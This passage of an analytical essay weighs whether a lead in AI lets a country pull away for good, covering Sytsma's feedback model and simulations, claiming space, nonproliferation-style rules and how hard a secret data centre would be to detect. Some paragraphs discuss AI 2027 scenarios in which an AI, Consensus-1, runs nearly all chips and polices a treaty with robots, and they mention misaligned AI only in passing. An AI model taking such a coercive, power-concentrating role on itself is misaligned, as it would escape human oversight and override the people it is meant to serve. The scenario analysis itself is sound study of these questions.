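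A reader of the essay on LessWrong thought this underrated the leader, because once AIs do all the research, no human employees know the important secrets and spies have nobody to recruit. The reader also thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions are demanding for a small country. The head start would also have to last through years of factory building, and the leader's edge from better software might run out much sooner.

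Sytsma's model shows how a temporary head start can last without any intelligence explosion. The leader has better AI and uses it more widely. Both gaps tend to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but each also feeds the other, because better AI is worth using more and wider use produces data for improving it. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps keep growing when

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

Here β and ρ are the strengths of the two feedbacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the gaps would otherwise shrink. If both gaps would shrink at 20% a year, λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. With feedbacks of 10% a year, βρ is 0.01, so the follower catches up. With feedbacks of 30%, βρ is 0.09, and the leader pulls away permanently.

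Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years:

| Head start | If investment adjusts quickly | If it adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. In the simulations, a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks by itself at a rate drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of them had a positive rate by design. Among those that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% did. It is more useful to compare the rows, where making the head start eight times as long raises the share by less than 20 percentage points. The feedbacks therefore matter more than the length of the head start.

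Economic dominance also takes a long time in the model. Even when AI quality was self-reinforcing, the leader needed about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. A follower that waited until the leader was five times richer and then took strong countermeasures avoided that gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. The model leaves out war and misaligned AI, either of which could end the contest much sooner.

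### Keeping later projects from catching up

A leader that wins once may still face projects that reach the same level later, since latecomers will eventually catch up if AI or technology in general approaches a limit. Forethought suggests that space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay richer even after others had matched its technology. But a country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if the others understood what was at stake.

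Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to use their lead to set rules for everyone else, as the United States did with nuclear weapons when it offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. This is a better precedent for slowing the spread of a technology than for stopping it, since the United States could not prevent the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and nine countries have it today. Advanced chips are at least as hard to make as bomb material, which would help a leader enforce such rules, but algorithms are much easier to copy.

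In *AI 2027*, the winners largely avoid this problem because nearly all chips run Consensus-1. *AI 2027* does consider cheating under a simpler agreement, in which both countries switch off their AI chips. It says that a secret data centre with 5% of the earlier computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate of how research depends on hardware implies a speed of about 30%. That estimate assumes that the number of researchers stays the same, but AI researchers would have to share the secret chips with their experiments, so the true speed is probably between 5% and 30%. A secret project would need 20 years to make one year of progress at 5% speed but just over three years at 30%, which would leave inspectors far less time to find it.

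The four-way race scenario also relies on Consensus-1. One reader of the AI Futures Project story explained that this AI would have to act as a police force, using robots to stop anyone who took more of space than the treaty allowed. Veld and *AI 2027* assume that such an AI keeps following its orders for as long as the treaty lasts, and that nobody finds a way to build a rival on ordinary hardware. Aschenbrenner assumes that the democracies will stay far enough ahead to enforce their rules, but doesn't work out how they would detect a small secret project once the necessary algorithms were widely known. In contrast, one Centre for Future Generations scenario has a European company start late and almost match the American and Chinese leaders within the year.
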